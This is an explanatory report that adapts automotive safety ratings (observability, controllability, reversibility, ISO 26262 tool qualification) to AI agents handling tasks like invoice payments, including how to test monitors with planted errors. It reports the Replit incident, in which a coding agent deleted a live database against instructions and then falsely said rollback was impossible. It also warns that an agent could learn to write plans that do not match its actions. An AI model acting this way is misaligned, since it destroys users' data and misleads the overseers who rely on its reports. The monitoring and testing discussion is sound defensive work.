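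A crash meets all three conditions almost automatically, since the program stops, the draft is missing and anyone can notice this without knowing the right account number. A fluent wrong answer has the same format and tone as a right one, so the reviewer has to look up the answer independently. *Simulation-based Safety Assessment of High-level Reliability Models* (2020) draws the same distinction for steering sensors. The car always detects a sensor that shuts down, but a drifting sensor appears to work while its output is wrong. If two of the three sensors drift, they outvote the good one. AI reviewers that share an error can outvote a correct reviewer in the same way.

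This difference can make a more accurate model more dangerous. Suppose a system fails on 100 of 10,000 invoices, with 90 crashes and 10 wrong drafts. The clerk catches 80 per cent of wrong drafts and misses two. An update then replaces the crashes with guesses, half of them correct. Failures drop from 100 to 55, but all 55 are now wrong drafts, and the clerk misses 11. Crashes also cause harm, such as late payments, but that belongs in the severity rating.

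### How well people and programs catch errors

A single catch rate for all human reviewers would be of little use, because a clerk checking one number against a reliable record has a far easier job than a lawyer reading a long contract. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper with no new experiment, proposes planting errors to measure how many each reviewer catches, and comparing the reviewer's override rate with the machine's error rate. If the invoice system gets one draft in 200 wrong, 4,000 drafts should contain about 20 errors. A clerk who rejected only four of those drafts caught at most about a fifth of the errors.

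Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for that count. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Agreement between reviewers and a model can also mislead. The human auditors in *MASIF* confirmed most of the errors that a model had marked, but checking marked errors can't reveal the ones the model missed.

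Ghanem also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. That seems sensible, although the paper lists the benefit as an untested hypothesis.

Automated checks performed well in the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. AI-based systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, or 86 per cent. They also found 18 real, previously unknown flaws. The 86 per cent is the finalists' combined score, so a single system presumably found fewer. Even the combined score is below the 90 per cent that ISO 26262 sets for hardware at ASIL B.

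Ghanem cites older results that show how much a score can depend on the test. One code model scored 68 per cent on a common benchmark for finding vulnerabilities, using a measure that counts both missed flaws and false alarms, but only about 3 per cent after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. In another study, trivial renaming changed GPT-4's verdict on whether code was vulnerable in about one case in six. Current models are much stronger, but a company can still test its own checker by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as names, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

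Earlier research cited by Boston and colleagues found that language models grading other models' work agree with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, though they tend to favour longer answers and are sensitive to the order in which answers appear. Agreement is a weak measure when errors are rare. If one draft in 200 is wrong, a program that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.5 per cent of the time but catches no errors. The model that labelled most of the MAST runs had a milder form of this problem.

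Planted errors can also be easier to catch than real ones. Ghanem suggests a ratio to test for this:

ρ = miss rate on the system's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently

If a checker misses 5 per cent of the errors that staff planted but 20 per cent of the system's own, the ratio ρ is 4. A test using only planted errors would then put coverage at 95 per cent, when coverage of the system's own errors is 80 per cent. A ratio above 1 suggests that the checker shares some of the system's blind spots. To measure ρ, staff have to find the system's own errors another way, such as a slow manual check of a few thousand old invoices.

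Developers now also report limits to reading a model's stated reasoning as a sign that something has gone wrong.

A sensitive checker can raise so many false alarms that a clerk gets used to dismissing them and soon dismisses some of the true ones too. Suppose a program catches 90 per cent of the 50 errors in 10,000 invoices and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the correct ones. It raises 45 true alarms and 199 false ones, so more than four in five alarms waste the clerk's time.

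### Tracing a failure to a step

Noticing that a payment went to the wrong firm doesn't reveal which step caused the error. Even the human annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* disagreed about which step was at fault. Such disagreement makes automated tracing hard to evaluate, because a program's answer may differ from a label that is itself doubtful.

Planted errors avoid the problem because the team knows where it put them. The team can plant errors at chosen steps, let the runs continue, and count how often the tracer identifies the right step and how often it identifies at least the right stage, which is often sufficient for choosing a remedy.

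For a natural failure, the team can correct a suspected step and replay the run from there. Agents don't behave identically each time, so one replay proves little. If the original version fails in 18 of 20 replays and the corrected one in 3 of 20, the step clearly affects the outcome. It may still not be the original mistake, since a late correction can make a run succeed even though it went wrong earlier. Wang and colleagues found that the original mistake usually occurs early, so someone reading backwards from the end would go through most of the run before reaching it.

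### A test of monitoring and triage

Boston and colleagues used planted errors to test a whole monitoring system. They generated accounts for 120 fictional manufacturers, each with ten files such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, and used an early-stage AI system to audit them for unrecorded debts. For 100 companies, they ran a clean version and one with a single planted error, such as a wrong total or a mismatched supplier. The other 20 had only a clean version, for 220 runs in all. The audit system had two known faults. Its comparison component had nothing to compare, and the system read every document as if it were an invoice.

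Eight monitors, all based on rules or statistics rather than language models, examined the records of these runs. They covered the quality of the results, whether the system followed a suitable process, and its efficiency. The statistical monitors looked for unusual values with a z-score:

z = (value − average) / standard deviation

Most of them flagged a value more than two standard deviations from the average, either among the documents in one run or across all runs. Boston and colleagues also measured how much the number of findings varied between runs, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. They expected variation to help separate runs with errors from clean ones.

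| Type of monitor | What it examines | Findings | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a run | Documents in the same run | 10,136 | 0.02 for the main monitor |
| Across runs | One run against the others | 97 | 1.25 |
| Structural | Files expected against files processed | 220 | 0.00 |

That expectation failed, because the findings from runs with planted errors looked the same as those from clean runs. The misread documents alone produced about 46 findings per run, whether or not the accounts contained an error. Variation did distinguish faults that occurred every time from intermittent ones, which can help an engineer decide where to look.

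A z-score only flags unusual values, so it would miss an error that the system makes on every invoice. Small groups also limit the score, because in a group of ten no value can be more than about 2.85 standard deviations from an average that includes it. The study used a stricter threshold of 3 for timing, and runs had about ten documents each, so a timing monitor that compared documents within a run could never have raised an alarm. Two efficiency monitors had no findings, and this limit may explain at least one of those results.

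The triage system adapts FMEA and, in its full form, rates each finding by severity, probability and exposure. Exposure here means how much of the system a failure affects and for how long, not how often a situation arises. It replaces FMEA's detection rating, so the system ranks only the failures that monitors have found. Severity has four levels, adapted from a US military standard. People must review findings at the top two levels, while automated tracking and occasional sampling cover the third.

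In the experiment, triage used severity alone, because a single test system gave no basis for estimating probability or exposure. It sent 243 of the 10,453 findings to people, a 43-fold reduction. But all findings from a given monitor had the same severity, so triage only sorted them by monitor. The simulator also counted hidden Mac files as documents, so its expected count was 20 files instead of ten. This error produced 220 of the 243 findings, leaving 23 for people to investigate.

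The reduction in workload is therefore weak evidence for the triage, since ignoring every finding would have reduced the workload further. The paired runs are more useful because they showed that the monitors couldn't detect any of the five kinds of planted error while the audit system had its known faults. Boston and colleagues expect error detection to become possible once engineers repair those faults, but they haven't tested that.

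### A scale for observability

The scale proposed below combines the timing of a check, as in Accendo Reliability's scale, with evidence that the check can recognise the failure. The 90 per cent threshold comes from the ASIL B hardware target and is otherwise arbitrary.

| Level | How the failure would come to light | Evidence the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-evident | The task stops, or a fixed rule blocks the output | Planted failures of this kind stop the task every time |
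| 2. Reliably caught | A check compares every output with an independent source before anyone relies on it | Planted errors show at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence |
| 3. Partly caught | The check misses more than that, or covers only a sample | A measured catch rate, multiplied by the share of outputs checked |
| 4. Recorded | A signal exists, but nobody regularly checks it or nobody has tested the check | An example of the signal in the logs |
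| 5. Hidden | The wrong output looks right, and nothing independent contradicts it | None; assume that nobody notices |

The team rates the observability of each failure mode separately. This rating does not include how much time remains after someone notices the failure, which matters for reversibility, or ISO 26262's separate rating for detecting errors in software tools.

Sampling deserves a low rating for one-off errors. If the clerk checks one draft in ten and catches 90 per cent of the errors in it, coverage is 9 per cent. If an error affects 50 drafts, the clerk has about a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once, though many of the other affected payments may have gone out by then.

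In the invoice task, a crash is level 1. A misread digit is level 2 if the clerk compares every draft with a reliable record and has passed a test with planted errors. It is level 4 if nobody has run the test. An outdated supplier record is level 5 if the clerk consults the same database as the system, because the wrong account number will match. The first sign of the error would probably be a call from the supplier about the missing payment.

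## Controllability and reversibility: whether harm can be averted or undone

Each failure needs two more ratings. Controllability is the chance that someone or something stops the harm before it happens, and reversibility is how far people can repair it afterwards. Both are needed because when a supplier calls about a missing payment, it is too late to stop the payment, but the company may still get the money back.

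### What controllability means in a car

In practice, each controllability class in ISO 26262 represents the share of people who can react in time. By the usual figures, at least 99 per cent of drivers or other road users can avoid the harm in class C1, and at least 90 per cent in C2. C3 covers events that fewer than 90 per cent of drivers can control, according to *Agonising Over ASILS* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018). ISO labels the annex on rating hazards "informative", so such figures are guidance, not requirements.

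The controllability classes assume an average driver in suitable condition, with standard training (*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, 2018). A clerk who is new to the job or on the phone would not meet the equivalent standard.

Controllability is easy to confuse with severity. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on hazard analysis, describes a car slowing down at 40 km/h near an urban intersection while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. Experts rated the event C1, but a model rated it C3, apparently based on how bad a collision would be. The higher rating raised the result from ASIL B to ASIL D.

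Some arithmetic supports the experts. At a steady 40 km/h, the car would cover 33 metres in about 3 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road takes about 9 metres, so if the brakes still work, the driver has roughly 2.2 seconds to react. That may be too short for some drivers, since Ellims and Monkhouse cite brake reaction times from 0.32 seconds to more than 4.

They attribute this spread to whether the driver has learned a response to the event. Drivers correct a sudden pull to one side almost by reflex, because they have learned to do so when driving through wind and puddles. Ellims and Monkhouse triggered faults in a car with in-wheel motors, and over 89 runs the drivers generally began to correct the steering within half a second. Without a learned response, people may freeze or do the wrong thing. One of the two engineers needed at least a second to react on first seeing the flashing amber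 lights of an emergency stop signal.

Office staff have learned responses too. A clerk knows what to do when a draft is missing, but probably not when an AI agent has renamed its own account. The company can teach staff what to do by having them practice responding to the failures listed on its FMEA worksheet.

### What a driver trial can show

To test controllability, engineers put ordinary drivers in a simulator or on a test track, trigger the fault and count how many avoid the harm. *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI* (HMI stands for human–machine interface) recommends at least 20 valid participants. The number comes from the Response Code of Practice, a guide to testing driver-assistance systems, under which engineers can claim, if all 20 pass, that 85 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm.

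The reasoning is the same as for clean runs of an AI system, except that p is now the share of drivers who can control the fault:

p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86

If drivers control the fault in all 20 trials, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at least 86 per cent of drivers can control it. This is slightly below the 90 per cent threshold for controllability class C2, but engineers commonly accept the result as evidence for that class.

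| Drivers tested, all successful | Share of drivers who can cope, at 95% confidence | Class by the usual figures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | At least 86% | Just short of C2 |
| 29 | At least 90% | C2 |
| 299 | At least 99% | C1 |

A fault that 95 per cent of drivers can control belongs in C2, but only 36 per cent of 20-driver trials of such a fault would end without a failure. If one driver fails, the team needs 46 drivers instead of 29 to show that at least 90 per cent can control the fault. Few companies will recruit 299 drivers to test one fault, so they usually rely on expert judgement to choose between C1 and C2.

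An AI team can run similar drills with its own staff, but the company may have only three clerks. Twenty drills with the same clerk show how that clerk copes but are weak evidence of how a replacement would. The drills should also be unannounced, since a clerk who expects an error will be watching for it.

### A condition on time

What carries over from cars to AI tasks is a race between a response and a harm. The response wins if:

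t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

Here t(harm) is the time from the failure until the harm occurs if nobody intervenes. Its close counterpart in ISO 26262 is the fault-tolerant time interval. All four times vary, so controllability is the probability that the condition holds. Average times can mislead. For example, a clerk who usually responds in a minute but takes an hour during lunch will respond too late to failures at lunchtime.

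Suppose the company's payments go out automatically at 17:00 unless the clerk cancels them. The system writes a wrong draft at 10:00, which leaves seven hours to stop the payment. The clerk finds the error at 14:30, spends an hour reaching the supplier to confirm the account, and takes five minutes to cancel. The whole response takes 5 hours 35 minutes, which is less than seven hours, so the payment is not sent.

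If the system writes the same draft at 16:00, after the clerk has finished checking, the payment goes out an hour later without anyone having looked at it. The task, the model and the clerk are the same, and only the timing differs. Holding all drafts written after 14:00 until the next day's run would solve the problem at almost no cost.

The second task is much faster. The system releases payments itself through an instant-payment service, and the money arrives 10 seconds later. An alarm appears after 1 second, the clerk sees it 30 seconds later, decides within a minute and takes 5 seconds to press stop. These steps take up to 96 seconds in total, so the clerk can't stop the first payment in time even if the monitor catches every error.

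Stopping late can still prevent further harm. If the system is working through a batch of 500 payments and sends one every two seconds, about 48 have gone out after 96 seconds, and the clerk can still stop the other 452. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. If the loss was spread evenly, stopping one minute sooner would have saved nearly $10 million.

The company can also lengthen t(harm). Holding every payment for two minutes gives the clerk 130 seconds, enough for a 96-second response. Suppliers who normally wait 30 days for their money would not notice the delay. If a hold is impossible, as with a system that answers customers live, only an automatic block is fast enough.

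Ellims and Monkhouse treat controllability as the main way to reduce the risk from a component failure, because physics largely determines the severity of a crash and designers can't choose how often people drive on motorways. AI tasks offer more ways to reduce risk. For example, a company that uses AI to make payments can also cap the size of each payment or the number per hour, which reduces severity and gives people more time to intervene.

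### Controllability without a driver

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* concludes that controllability will generally be rated C3 at Level 3 and above on the industry's scale of driving automation. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 the car needs no driver. If the rating is always C3, it no longer distinguishes a vehicle with an excellent backup system from one with none.

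Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work at Torc Robotics, propose restoring the distinction by splitting controllability into transferability and predictability. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving system to a fallback and reach a safe state in time, without creating new hazards. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they must commit to a response.

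| Class | Fallback | What the tests show |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Fully redundant, with no interruption | The vehicle consistently reaches a safe state in time |
| T1 | Reliable, with reduced performance | It usually does, under stated conditions |
| T2 | Partial or uncertain | It fails in identifiable conditions, or can only stop in its lane |
| T3 | None defined or achievable | It is often too late, or the place where it stops is dangerous |

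The team assigns the class from the lower confidence bound on the fallback's success rate, so 20 successes in 20 tests would count as a rate of 86 per cent. The proposal gives no numerical thresholds, which are to be set for each kind of vehicle and situation.

It also compares a vehicle's designed fallback with the fallback the vehicle can achieve in a given scene. A truck designed to pull onto the shoulder may be T1 by design, but on a bridge without a shoulder it can only stop in its lane, which is T2. If the gap is one class, the engineers must qualify the claim, collect more evidence or keep the truck off such roads. If the gap is two or more classes, the claim is invalid for that scene.

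For predictability, a monitor checks whether the vehicle moves as people would expect, whether its intention is clear, whether its signals match its movements, and whether it brakes or swerves for no visible reason. The worst of the four results determines the class, from P0 to P3. Intent clarity uses a formula from information theory:

clarity = 1 − H / log(number of possible manoeuvres)

H is the entropy of an observer's beliefs, a measure of uncertainty. If a pedestrian thinks a car is 90 per cent likely to turn and 10 per cent likely to go straight, the clarity is 0.53. An even split gives 0. The score measures only confidence, so a pedestrian who is 90 per cent sure of the wrong manoeuvre also gives 0.53. A companion measure corrects this by recording when the observer becomes confident of the car's true intention, which must be early enough to leave time for a response.

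The two classes combine into one controllability class:

C = min(3, T + penalty), where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3

| Fallback class | With P0 or P1 | With P2 | With P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T0** | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| **T1** | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| **T2** | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| **T3** | C3 | C3 | C3 |

Shinde and colleagues offer the rule as an illustration. One alternative, which they call conservative, takes the worse of the two classes. It is stricter for T0 with P3 (C3 instead of C2) but more lenient for T2 with P2 (C2 instead of C3). They have no data on hazardous events to show which rule predicts harm better.

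The proposal also fits awkwardly with ordinary hazard analysis, which ignores safeguards. Counting a fallback as controllability lowers the apparent need for protection, so counting it again as that protection would credit it twice. Shinde and colleagues prohibit this unless the fallback is part of the item's definition. They also describe their class as supplementary evidence that should not relax an ASIL. But they enter it in the controllability column, which helps determine the ASIL, so a company under commercial pressure could easily ignore the distinction.

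*A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* independently extends controllability to the vehicle's own ability to manage risk. It keeps people in the calculation and adds a factor for human misuse, which suits AI tasks that still involve a clerk.

Transferability applies well to agents. An agent that runs into a problem can stop, continue with reduced permissions such as writing drafts only, or hand over to another system. Stopping isn't always safe, because an agent that halts halfway through a money transfer may have debited one account without crediting the other. The gap between what a control is designed to do and what it achieves matters as much as it does on the bridge. A stop button may halt the agent while 30 payments already in the bank's queue still go out, and the company can find this out only by testing the button.

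Predictability carries over less fully to office agents, because engineers can compare a car's path with records of normal driving, but nobody has a comparable record of normal behaviour for most office agents. The timing requirement is still useful. If a clerk needs ten minutes to assess a plan, the agent should show it at least ten minutes before acting, and its actions should then match the plan.

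Shinde and colleagues warn that if engineers train a planner to score well on the predictability monitor, the score is no longer independent evidence that the planner is predictable. An AI agent rewarded for clear plans might likewise learn to write clear plans that don't match what it does, so someone has to compare the plans with the actions in the log.

### What happens to people who supervise

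A person supervising a system may not be able to step in. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* tested 32 drivers in a simulator as they supervised a system that steered and controlled speed. When the system reached its limits in a bend, all 32 left their lane and moved into the oncoming one. The upper bound on the share of drivers who could have held the lane is about 9 per cent, which would make the event C3.

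Part of the delay came from drivers having to put their hands back on the wheel. Their steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, and a car at 80 km/h travels 26 to 39 metres in that time.

In another scenario, the car braked for no reason and the driver had to press the accelerator to override it. Twenty-five of the 32 drivers failed to do so. Half had received the kind of explanation found in a vehicle manual, so at least nine of those 16 must have failed. A written explanation in the clerk's handbook is unlikely to be much more effective.

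Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, also found that hand position made a significant difference when a fault turned the steering wheel. With at least one hand on the wheel, drivers of the test vehicle could recover from an unexpected torque of up to 1.7 newton metres that built up at 5 newton metres per second. The result supports limiting the size and speed of a disturbance as well as requiring drivers to be attentive. An equivalent limit for an AI agent might be ten payments an hour until the team knows how quickly its staff respond.

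People may respond faster to failures when they share the work with the automation. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, with traded control, in which only one of them drives at a time. Drivers reacted faster to simulated failures under shared control. Those who felt sufficiently in control tended to react more slowly, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The correlation was weak, at about 0.24, and doesn't show that confidence caused the delay, but it is still a reason to measure supervisors' reaction times instead of asking them whether they feel in control.

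These studies concern late reactions and provide little evidence about automation bias in the office, where a clerk has enough time but accepts a wrong draft because the system is usually right. The conditions for this bias are certainly present. If one draft in 200 is wrong and a clerk checks 40 a day, a working week passes between errors on average, and each correct draft in between makes checking seem unnecessary. The programmers' overconfidence in the study that Ghanem cites also suggests a risk of automation bias.

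*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes two ways to involve a person. A checkpoint pauses the agent at a fixed step, however confident it is. Escalation pauses it when the agent judges that it can't safely continue, for instance because the inputs contradict each other. Escalation interrupts less often, but it misses errors that the agent doesn't detect. A checkpoint catches those only if the person checks properly.

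Both therefore need something that keeps the person involved. The clerk could type the last four digits of the account number from the supplier record before the draft shows them, much as a driver keeps a hand on the wheel. Planting errors would expose the clerk to mistakes more often and let the company measure how quickly the clerk responds. The typing rule is a guess based on the driving studies, and the company should test it by comparing the share of errors the clerk catches with and without it.

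One person can also supervise too many agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a span of control, the number of workers one manager can manage effectively, and ask how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. They don't give a number, because it depends on the work. A clerk can reach the limit quickly. If 20 alarms an hour come in at random and each takes the clerk 65 seconds to resolve, the clerk is busy 36 per cent of the time, so more than a third of alarms have to wait. With the two-minute hold on payments, any alarm that waits longer than 34 seconds is resolved too late.

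### Why repair needs its own rating

Controllability covers only the time before harm occurs. An agent can delete a file too quickly for anyone to intervene, but if a good backup exists, the file may be restored in minutes. A letter that the agent prints tonight for collection tomorrow is easy to intercept, but once the recipient has read a confidential paragraph in it, nobody can undo the disclosure. Averaging the controllability and reversibility ratings would give the two cases similar scores and hide the fact that the file needs a working backup while the letter needs a check before collection.

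Repair also fills a gap in Srivastava and Sah's model, which treats harm as certain once a failed output takes effect. Let S be the loss from a failure, r the share that the company recovers and k the cost of recovering it:

net loss = S × (1 − r) + k

Suppose a misdirected payment is £4,000 and an attempted recall costs £50 in staff time. If the company acts within an hour and recovers 80 per cent on average, the net loss is £850. If it acts a week later and recovers 20 per cent, the net loss is £3,250. If one payment in 200 is misdirected and nobody checks them, the expected loss per invoice is £4.25 in the first case and £16.25 in the second. The recovery rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a team should estimate r for the time at which people usually notice the error.

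### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

An exact rollback restores the state that existed before the action, so the record is the same as if the error had never happened. Compensation leaves the action in place and adds a new one to offset it, such as a refund, a correction or a second payment. If a wrong payment is refunded, for example, the bank statement still shows both transactions.

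Restoring the record may do nothing about what people or programs did with it in the meantime. If the agent overwrites a supplier's bank details on Monday and the clerk restores them on Thursday, the database is correct again, but three days of payments have gone to the wrong account. The two repairs also have different time limits:

| Action | Exact rollback, and until when | Compensation, and until when |
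|---|---|---|
| Overwrites bank details | Restore the old entry, while the change history exists; harmless only before the next payment | Recall the wrong payments, until the recipient withdraws the money |
| Deletes a database | Restore a backup, until the company overwrites it | Re-enter recent work, while staff still have the documents |
| Pays the wrong account | None after the bank has executed the payment | Request a recall and pay the supplier, before it stops deliveries |
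| Cancels an order | Withdraw the cancellation, until the supplier acts on it | Order again, possibly at a higher price, while stock lasts |
| Emails private data to an outsider | Stop the message, until it leaves the outbox | Ask for deletion and warn those affected, before anyone misuses the data |

Rollback can also cause new damage, and the longer the delay, the more it can cause. If the last backup is from midnight and the error happens at 15:00, restoring the whole database removes 15 hours of correct changes along with the wrong one. With a log of individual changes, the team can reverse only those the agent made. But if someone has since edited the same record, a person has to decide which version is right.

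### Reversibility belongs to the action

Safin and Balta point out that requiring approval for a risky action, as companies often do, does not make the action easier to undo. They treat reversibility as a property of the action itself, determined by what the software tool does and how difficult a rollback is in practice. A payment to the wrong account is equally hard to recall whether a clerk approved it or the system sent it alone. Approval should count only toward controllability, which it can improve by adding a chance to stop the payment.

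Their five levels of agency describe what a system can perceive and affect, and the top two differ in how easily an agent's actions can be undone. At level 4, an agent writes drafts, pending records and other entries that are easy to undo. At level 5, it makes final submissions, payments and changes to official records. Write staging, one of their tactics, can keep an agent's work at level 4 until a separate step commits it. This postpones the irreversible step but does not make it reversible.

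Safin and Balta consider an agent viable even under strict rules if it can only read external sources and post briefings to an internal dashboard. Such an agent can't damage an official record, but a manager may act on a false briefing before anyone corrects it. Deleting the briefing fully reverses the agent's action but doesn't undo the manager's decision.

An action's name isn't enough to determine whether it is reversible, because the effects of the same command can be undone in one company and permanent in another. Tomašev and colleagues list database deletion as irreversible, along with financial trades and sent emails. That is a sensible default, but whether a deleted database can be recovered depends on the backups.

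An incident in July 2025 shows the difference between controllability and reversibility. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

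Controllability was close to zero, because an instruction was the only barrier and the deletion left no time to react. Reversibility was much better than the agent claimed. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand, or left the problem until the backup expired. The assessment of whether people can undo a failure should not come from the system that caused it.

### Building and testing a rollback

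Suppose an agent changes a supplier's record, drafts a payment and emails the supplier. Before each step, a separate program saves the old value and notes how to reverse the step. If the run fails, the program works backwards, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. It emails the supplier a correction, because it can't recall the first message, then deletes the draft payment and restores the record.

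Recovery is much easier if the agent emails the supplier only after drafting the payment and passing every check. Any failure before the email can then be rolled back exactly, whereas if the email goes first, every later failure requires compensation. For a task with several irreversible steps, the team can at least move them as late as possible and place a checkpoint just before the first.

The agent must be unable to alter or delete the backup. An agent with permission to delete a database and its backups can destroy both with one mistaken command, a common-cause failure. The log must also cover everything the agent can change. For example, when Wang and colleagues' agent renamed itself "Alex Turner", restoring the project files would have left the false name in the directory.

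A team can test all this in a copy of the system by letting the agent make a known set of wrong changes, running the rollback and comparing every record with the original. Twenty perfect restorations show a success rate of at least 86 per cent, by the same calculation as for drivers. Repeating one restoration 20 times proves much less, since a table missing from the backup will be missing every time. The tests should vary the records, the step at which the run fails and the delay before the rollback, and should include changes that other people make during that delay.

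The team should also time the rollback, starting from the moment someone decides to roll back. If restoring the supplier database takes six hours and payments go out in four, the company must stop the payment run as well.

### A scale for each rating

Both scales below are proposals. The controllability percentages come from the driver classes, and the split between rollback and compensation comes from the cases above.

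The controllability rating assumes that a check has caught the error, because observability already covers the errors that nobody notices:

P(harm averted) = P(noticed) × P(stopped in time | noticed)

If a clerk notices 90 per cent of wrong drafts and stops 90 per cent of those in time, the company averts 81 per cent of the wrong payments. Drills for rating controllability should therefore count only the errors that the clerk or program noticed, but include the time it took to notice them.

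| Controllability | Who or what stops the harm | Evidence the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic | A program blocks the action without waiting for a person | About 299 varied tests without a late block, to show 99% |
| 2. Dependable | A person stops it in time in at least 90% of cases | At least 29 unannounced drills without a failure, covering everyone who does the job |
| 3. Uncertain | A person can stop it, but less often, or nobody has shown how often | The times for noticing, deciding and acting, and the time until harm |
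| 4. Too late for the first | Some harm arrives before anyone can act, but a person can prevent the rest | A tested stop, and a count of the actions that escape before it works |
| 5. None | All the harm arrives first, or nobody is on duty | None; assume that nobody intervenes |

The team should use the reversibility level that applies when people usually notice the failure, since a repair that is possible only in the first hour doesn't help if the failure is noticed a week later.

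| Reversibility | What people can restore | Evidence the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exact and quick | The earlier state, before anyone has relied on the wrong one | A timed restoration in a copy of the system |
| 2. Exact but costly | The earlier state, after long delays or with the loss of later work | The same test, with a count of the lost work |
| 3. Compensable | Nearly all the value, through a refund, correction or replacement that the company controls | Past cases or contract terms, with the deadline |
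| 4. Partly compensable | Only some of the value, or only if an outsider cooperates | The share recovered in past cases |
| 5. Permanent | Nothing that matters to the victim | None |

An unreleased wrong draft is level 1 for reversibility. A payment to a stranger is level 4, because recovery depends on the recipient and the recipient's bank. For controllability, an instant payment to a stranger with no hold is level 5. The two-minute hold lowers this to level 3, and it falls to level 2 if the clerk stops the payment in time in 29 unannounced drills.

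## ISO 26262's rules for software tools, applied to AI assistants

Part 8, clause 11 of ISO 26262 covers the software that engineers use to develop a car, such as compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, and programs that run tests. The results of a tool's mistakes can end up in the vehicle even though the tool itself doesn't. The clause is probably the closest thing in the standard to a rating for AI tasks, because it concerns work that people hand to software and then rely on.

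### How engineers rate a tool

A team rates each use of a tool separately, starting with a list of what the tool could get wrong. Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* describes a full FMEA for this step. The team then gives two ratings, which Iskande, in *ISO 26262 Essentials*, defines roughly as follows:

| Rating | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tool impact | TI1 | A tool error can neither put a fault into a safety-related part nor cause engineers to miss one |
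| | TI2 | All other cases |
| Tool error detection | TD1 | High confidence that something will prevent or detect the wrong output |
| | TD2 | Medium confidence |
| | TD3 | All other cases |

The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 use is always TCL1. For a TI2 use, the TCL has the same number as the detection class, so TD3 gives TCL3.

Siemens describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, whereas Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls it the lowest level, because a team with strong checks needs little confidence in the tool itself. The second reading is safer for AI, since a TCL1 rating is not evidence that a model writes good code. Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* adds that achieving TCL1 can cost more than qualifying the tool if people have to do the checks by hand. Validas sells qualification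 services, but its point is sound.

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team has to qualify it, which means collecting evidence that the tool is fit for that use. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a set of slides from 2013, lists four methods. The standard recommends all four at every ASIL, and highly recommends some of them:

| Method | What the team has to show | Highly recommended at TCL2 | Highly recommended at TCL3 |
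|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence from use | The unchanged tool has worked in the same use, with enough data and a record of known errors | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
| Evaluation of the development process | The supplier followed a recognised process | ASIL A to C | ASIL A and B |
| Validation | Tests show that the tool meets its requirements, and how it reacts to abnormal conditions | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |
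| Development to a safety standard | The supplier followed the relevant parts of a standard such as ISO 26262 | ASIL D | ASIL C and D |

Teams can often avoid having to qualify a tool by adding checks. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed a chain of 37 tools, 11 of which needed qualification. After the developers added some checks and restrictions, only one tool still needed it. Most of these measures took little effort, such as inspecting a log of compiler calls. They made the other ten tools' errors easier to catch or prevent, but didn't make the tools themselves more reliable.

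### Propagation and observability in two ratings

Tool impact is a crude, two-class rating of propagation. It records whether an error can reach the product, either directly or by hiding an existing fault, but not how far the error spreads. Tool error detection is close to observability, but it also counts measures that prevent errors.

The TCL doesn't depend on how often the tool makes mistakes, how bad the consequences would be, or whether anyone could repair them. Severity matters only later, when the ASIL determines which qualification methods the team should use. Leaving out the error rate suits AI, where a measured failure rate can become out of date overnight, but it also means that two tools could both be TD1 while letting through very different numbers of errors. If a check catches 95 per cent of errors, one error a year gets through from a tool that makes 20, and 100 get through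 from a tool that makes 2,000.

The same logic also applies outside the car industry. The invoice system is TI2 because a wrong account number can end up in a payment. If the clerk checks drafts against the same outdated database, detection is TD3 and the task is TCL3.

### Three uses of one language model

Suppose a team developing brake software uses the same language model for three jobs. The ratings below are illustrative, and an assessor might disagree with them.

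| Use | Tool impact | Error detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting meeting notes | TI1, if nobody develops from the notes | Irrelevant | TCL1 |
| Generating safety-related code that engineers then fully test | TI2 | TD1, if the tests are independent and strong | TCL1 |
| Writing the tests | TI2 | TD3, unless something checks the tests | TCL3 |

The notes are harmless as long as people use them only to recall what they discussed. If the team agreed on a braking threshold in the meeting and an engineer copies it from the notes into a requirement, the use becomes TI2. The team can prevent this with a rule that requirements come only from the approved requirements database.

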